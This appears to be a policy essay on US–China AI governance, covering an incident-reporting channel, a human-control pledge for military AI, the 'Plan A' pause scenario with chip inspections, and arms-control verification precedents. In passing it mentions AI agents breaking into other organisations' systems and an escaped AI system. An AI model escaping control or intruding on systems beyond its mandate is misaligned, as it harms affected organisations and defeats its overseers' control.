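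Four days after Xi's visit ended, Trump said he did not want to work with him on governing AI because doing so would make it harder for American companies to build better products than their Chinese competitors. KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies* quotes him as saying, "We're leading now over China and everyone else," a lead he wanted to keep. His position isn't quite a contradiction, because a channel for reporting accidents wouldn't reduce that lead, whereas a joint limit on development might. The same article cites a September poll in which 55 percent of Americans said it would be good to slow AI development.

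Chinese expectations for the November talks were more specific. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, lists three possible topics: defining what counts as a major risk, settling which incidents to report and how quickly, and giving more countries a voice. It also called for consequences if a side failed to report. On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to share good practice in testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

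It is unclear whether the November round took place. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Bessent had said the meeting would advance the dialogue. Five days later, a photo caption in a Caixin opinion article, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described the next round as due in November. Gilad Abiri, the law professor who warned of mutually assured deregulation, wrote the article, which proposes that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

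The clearest result from Shenzhen concerned weapons. Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that AI should not launch major military actions without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In November 2024, President Biden and Xi had reached a narrower understanding that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither government has explained how the new agreement will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Even if they did, an outsider could hardly tell whether an officer had weighed a machine's recommendation or merely approved it.

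The incident channel could be useful because it would let one government warn the other about an escaped system or explain an attack that no official had ordered. But a government can pass on only what its companies have noticed and reported, and OpenAI needed 54 days to document its own breach of the Medicare portal. Nothing agreed so far would let either side detect whether the other was secretly training a more powerful model.

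### Plan A

Plan A, a detailed scenario by Larsen and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, describes what a full agreement could look like. As Gan summarises it, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They keep developing AI until 2035, pause when it reaches the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. During the pause, both countries declare their computing power, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, training takes place only in audited facilities, and research is open to scrutiny.

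The five-year pause is far longer than the 18.9 months in Gan's main example, or even the 31.8 months with cheaper monitoring. The comparison is rough, because the example has both countries pause much earlier in AI's development. But if computing power keeps growing at Gan's rate, the formula gives a response window of only about 16 days after five years, assuming two equal countries and a decisive lead of 12 months. Plan A's chip counts would therefore matter more than its planned length. If they kept nearly all chips under inspection, a party that cheated would have little computing power to use, however much the declared stock grew. The parties could also limit the production of new chips, as two of the eight proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison suggest, but cloud companies and their customers would bear the cost.

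Plan A leaves six years between the agreement and the pause, which gives inspectors time to practise while the stakes are lower. During those years, either government could also get new leaders or change its mind. The plan assumes that superintelligence won't be developed before its 2029 start.

### Whether agreement has to wait for a crisis

Trump's rejection of joint governance fits a common view that governments accept limits on a technology only after it has frightened them. Some past cases support this view. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. The Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, and by September governments had adopted a convention requiring them to notify each other of nuclear accidents. Similarly, on a smaller scale, Trump and Xi agreed to the AI incident channel months after American AI agents had broken into other organisations'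 systems.

But a crisis doesn't give governments a way to check an agreement. In 1958, Western and Soviet scientists met in Geneva to work out how to detect nuclear tests. When the crisis helped make a treaty politically possible in 1963, the governments banned only the tests that each could detect from outside the other's territory. They left out underground tests because they couldn't agree on inspections, and they continued those tests for decades.

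Preparing to verify a treaty doesn't ensure that it will take effect. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has a worldwide network of about 300 monitoring facilities, yet it has never entered into force, partly because the United States and China haven't ratified it. Better verification can remove a good reason for refusing an AI agreement, but a government that would rather stay ahead has other reasons to refuse.

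Waiting for a crisis is nevertheless the riskier plan. The world might not recover from the first large AI disaster. After a smaller one, each government might blame the other or decide that it needs stronger AI systems to protect itself. Even if both governments wanted an immediate pause, they would lack a complete register of chips, a tested way to audit training and inspectors whom both sides trusted.

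The employees of frontier companies who signed *Pacing the Frontier* took this practical view when they asked for tools instead of an immediate pause. People who disagree about whether to slow down can all support that request, because it leaves the choice open. It also requires less from Beijing than a treaty would. The United States could pay for research on audits, record where its new chips go and let foreign experts test inspection methods at an American data centre before China agreed to anything.
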